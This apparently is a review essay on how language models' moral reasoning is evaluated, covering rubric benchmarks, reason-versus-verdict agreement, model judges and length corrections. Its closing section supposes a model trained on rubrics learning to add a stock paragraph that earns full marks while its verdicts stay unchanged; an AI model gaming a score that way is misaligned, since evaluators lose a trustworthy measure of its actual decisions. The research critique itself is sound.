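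*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports scores for models' final answers to 100 of the same dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.9, slightly higher than two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 (70.9) and GPT-5.4 (68.2). The low score for its chain of thought was therefore probably based on the summary of that reasoning. A table that ranks some models on their chain of thought and others on a summary of it can't show much about how moral reasoning relates to model size or general ability.

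### The same verdict on different grounds

A rubric would be unnecessary if agreement on a verdict were good evidence of agreement on the reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short items from ETHICS, an older dataset of moral judgements. Seven language models and three people from a pool of five judged each item.

In three of the five item types, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Anyone who judged an everyday act wrong, for example, picked one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The list derives from Ross's duties, which the Andersons also used. In another type, somebody offers an excuse for not doing a duty. People and models decided whether the excuse was reasonable and then classified it, for instance as irrelevant to the duty or as morally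 wrong.

The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% or 89% of the items, but their reasons matched much less often. For the principles, Machidon and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of principles that both parties chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. Where each party chose only one reason, the measure is the share of choices that matched.

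| Reasons | Person with person | Leading model with leading model | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Classification of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason for a claim about fairness | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues don't report how often identical verdicts rested on different grounds, and that rate can't be calculated from the table. The table does show that people differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the models. The overlap between two people is only 0.42, which makes the overlap of 0.35 between people and models less alarming.

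The direction of the differences is better evidence. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay cash at the toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anybody else, but every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time. The models seem to have responded to the most shocking fact in the story instead of the connection between the excuse and the duty. They also cited promise-keeping much less often than the people, who cited it more than any other principle for excuses.

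A test that counts matching verdicts can miss differences in the reasons behind them. Suppose a neighbour promises to bring an 80-year-old woman her shopping but forgets, so she goes without supper. One judge objects to the broken promise and another to the hunger, but both say the neighbour did wrong. If her daughter brings her a meal, the first judge still objects but the second may not. A test that included only the first version of the story would record full agreement. GenEth's 88% agreement with ethicists has the same limitation, though anyone who doubts its reasons can at least read its clauses.

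The test needs pairs of cases in which the possible reasons lead to different verdicts, like the two versions of the forgotten shopping. Adding more items like the existing ones wouldn't solve the problem.

The study has limits. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and Machidon and colleagues chose the items by hand. They also point out that the results compare what people and models say, not how they decide.

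### Performance and competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This distinction explains why matching verdicts aren't enough to show good moral reasoning. A model could recommend the right patient for an organ transplant because of medical need, or because similar wording in its training data went with that answer. Only the first would be competence and give much reason to expect a good recommendation for the next patient.

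*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. A high rubric score doesn't rule this out, because such a model can still mention every consideration on the rubric.

The tests that Haas and colleagues propose, as UAB Reporter describes them, try to make imitation harder:

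- Language models have probably read the standard moral puzzles along with the published commentary, so testers should write new and adversarial ones. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- Testers should put the same case in different words and formats. Models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.
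- Testers should swap details in and out of a case, some morally relevant and some not. Deceiving one's spouse is more acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday.
- Norms differ between cultures, so some evaluations would have to be specific to a culture.

The third proposal resembles the counterfactual tests used for faithfulness, but it doesn't require an explanation. A researcher can replace the blood-pressure tablet with insulin, then with a tablet of a different colour, and see whether only the first change affects the decision. A robot that passed would have shown some competence even if it never gave a reason, but the daughter still wouldn't know why nobody called her.

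Someone still has to decide which details are relevant, but that is usually easier than deciding on the right verdict. For example, people can agree that the tablet's colour doesn't matter even if they disagree about whether to call the nurse.

Researchers have tested whether irrelevant changes to a prompt affect models' moral judgements, with mixed results. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding morally irrelevant material shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, and negative material was particularly likely to push them towards immoral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to option labels altered models' apparent preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars. But *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that irrelevant noise affected the format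 and level of detail of models' answers more than their moral content.

These findings may be compatible, because a model can raise the same considerations in both versions of a case and still reach different verdicts. If so, rubrics would give the two answers similar scores even though an irrelevant difference between the versions had changed the verdict.

Most tests also make the task easier than it would be in a care home. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 papers required models to pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. In the others, as in the climbing dilemma, the text already picks out most of these facts, such as that Alex is confused and slow to react. A care robot would have to pick out the untouched tablet from thousands of other observations that day, and no rubric for a written dilemma tests whether it would.

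May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about moral reasoning, which they treat as one essential part of competence. They accept that the relation between performance and competence raises deep questions, but think several recent papers have overstated their evidence that models reason poorly. This doesn't conflict with *Beyond Verdicts*, which Lazar also co-wrote, because that paper focuses more on criticising the tests than on judging how good the models are.

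### Whose morality is in the rubric

Marking with a rubric still relies on moral judgements, which the rubric's writers make in advance when they choose the criteria and weights. *Governing AI through character* calls turning disagreement into a score or a list "moral compression", and argues that this process determines which disagreements people can still act on.

Under the climbing rubric, an answer gets three points for explaining that turning back could lead to deaths by delaying a medical discovery. Someone who thinks that no research can justify taking a confused man up a mountain might consider this irrelevant and miss the points by leaving it out. An answer also loses three points if it claims that one option is universally correct, although some moral theories hold that certain acts are always wrong. Of the people who wrote the rubrics, 74% were male and 83% came from the United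 States, Britain or Canada.

Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics break the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general enough for most good answers to meet them. When they rewrote the rubrics to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. This increase came entirely from the change in rubrics and is larger than many of the gaps between models.

Chiu and colleagues told the rubric writers to be as neutral as possible between moral theories, and told reviewers to remove criteria that assumed controversial moral claims. They also had two groups of experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not reliably different. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't favour particular verdicts. But trained experts wrote both sets, so the rubrics may still favour a particular way of arguing.

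Their other reply is a second set of 150 examples with rubrics for five theories: Kant's ethics, utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and T. M. Scanlon's and David Gauthier's theories, which both base morality on agreement. Each model receives a definition of one theory and must reason using only that theory. In the case of the missed tablet, a utilitarian would consider everyone's overall welfare, while a virtue ethicist would ask what a kind and honest carer would do. The models scored about 65% for utilitarianism and 66% for Kant, but only 58% for Aristotle and 57% for Gauthier.

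Separate rubrics are fairer than a single one that claims neutrality, because a reader can see which standard an answer has met. They help less with the care home's decision, because it could learn that its robot reasons well as a Kantian and poorly as an Aristotelian and still have to choose between the two theories. All five theories also come from Western philosophy, as do almost all the frameworks in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues. Thirty examples per theory are too few to tell whether the models are worse at virtue ethics or the rubrics for it are harder to satisfy.

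Some researchers prefer to avoid human standards. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring structural conditions of competence before anyone decides what a model should value. This keeps the rubric writers' opinions out of the measurement, but a model could presumably have very consistent values that most people find repellent.

A published rubric has one clear advantage over ratings by lay readers, whose standards are hidden. Critics can see its standards and challenge them, for example by asking for the removal of the three points for the medical discovery.

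### What a model judge rewards

Lay readers tend to prefer longer and better-written moral arguments, and a language model scoring them might too. Length does affect the scores, if only because a longer text has more chances to mention an item on the list. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models did so well because they write out more of their reasoning. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five model families.

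The correction can reward saying little as easily as the original score rewards saying a lot. It multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that scored 80 with answers of 2,000 characters would drop to 40, while one that scored 15 with answers of 100 characters would rise to 150, although its answers might be little more than a verdict. Real models don't write that briefly, so the example is extreme, but comparing answers of similar length would be better.

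There is less evidence about whether fluent writing sways the judge. The yes-or-no format probably helps, because elegant prose can do little to change a judgment about whether an answer mentions repeated refusals. It can more easily affect judgments on criteria such as whether the conclusion follows from the analysis.

A model's score depends partly on how the philosophers who wrote the criteria phrased them. Zhu and Lazar had models write their own rubrics and found over 5,000 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion covered much the same moral point. When the judge applied both to the same answer, it marked the human version as met less often. Zhu and Lazar suggest that this partly explains the models' low scores.

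Zhu and Lazar themselves rely on model judges. In one comparison, they counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and those that appeared only in the human rubrics. The models had 2.26 times as many. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations counted as unique, and it also had the highest ratio of the 11 models, 4.44. That may be a coincidence, since GPT-5.4 could write the most thorough rubrics. A second judge from another company would have been an easy check.

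### Training for the score

Snoswell and colleagues hope that better evaluations will help developers train models to behave better. But training rewards whatever raises the score. A model trained on rubrics for care-home dilemmas might learn to give every answer an extra paragraph about autonomy, family, repeated refusals and the limits of its own knowledge. It would then get full marks on the four invented criteria, even though its verdicts could be the same as before and a reader could not learn from the paragraph what had produced them.

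The evidence for this is indirect. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to score better on faithfulness tests, where the gains came mainly from text that fitted the answer better. Zhu and Lazar's results also show how far a score can move while the model stays the same. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5 when it answered the dilemmas in the ordinary way. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write a rubric for each dilemma instead, its list covered 86.2% of the human rubric by weight.

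Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, and that the original test failed to bring this out. This is plausible, but another small model, Mistral 7B v0.1, covered 85.7%, more than the 83.6% covered by the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. A measure that ranks them in this order mostly rewards broad lists. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that organising considerations into a reasoned answer is a separate ability. If changing the instructions can add more than 30 points, training could probably add as many without improving any decision.

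Chiu and colleagues have kept half of their 1,000 dilemmas private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the test against memorised answers, but much less against a learned habit such as the all-purpose paragraph, which would work just as well on dilemmas the model had never seen.

Training on a rubric may still be useful. Medical students who learn a checklist for an examination may later ask patients better questions, and a model that has learned to write about repeated refusals may start taking them into account. To find out whether it does, a researcher would need a measure that the training didn't target. The care robot's developers could train it on rubrics, then change the number of days on which the woman had refused her tablet and see whether its decision changed at a sensible point. They could also change the colour of the tablet, which should not affect the decision.
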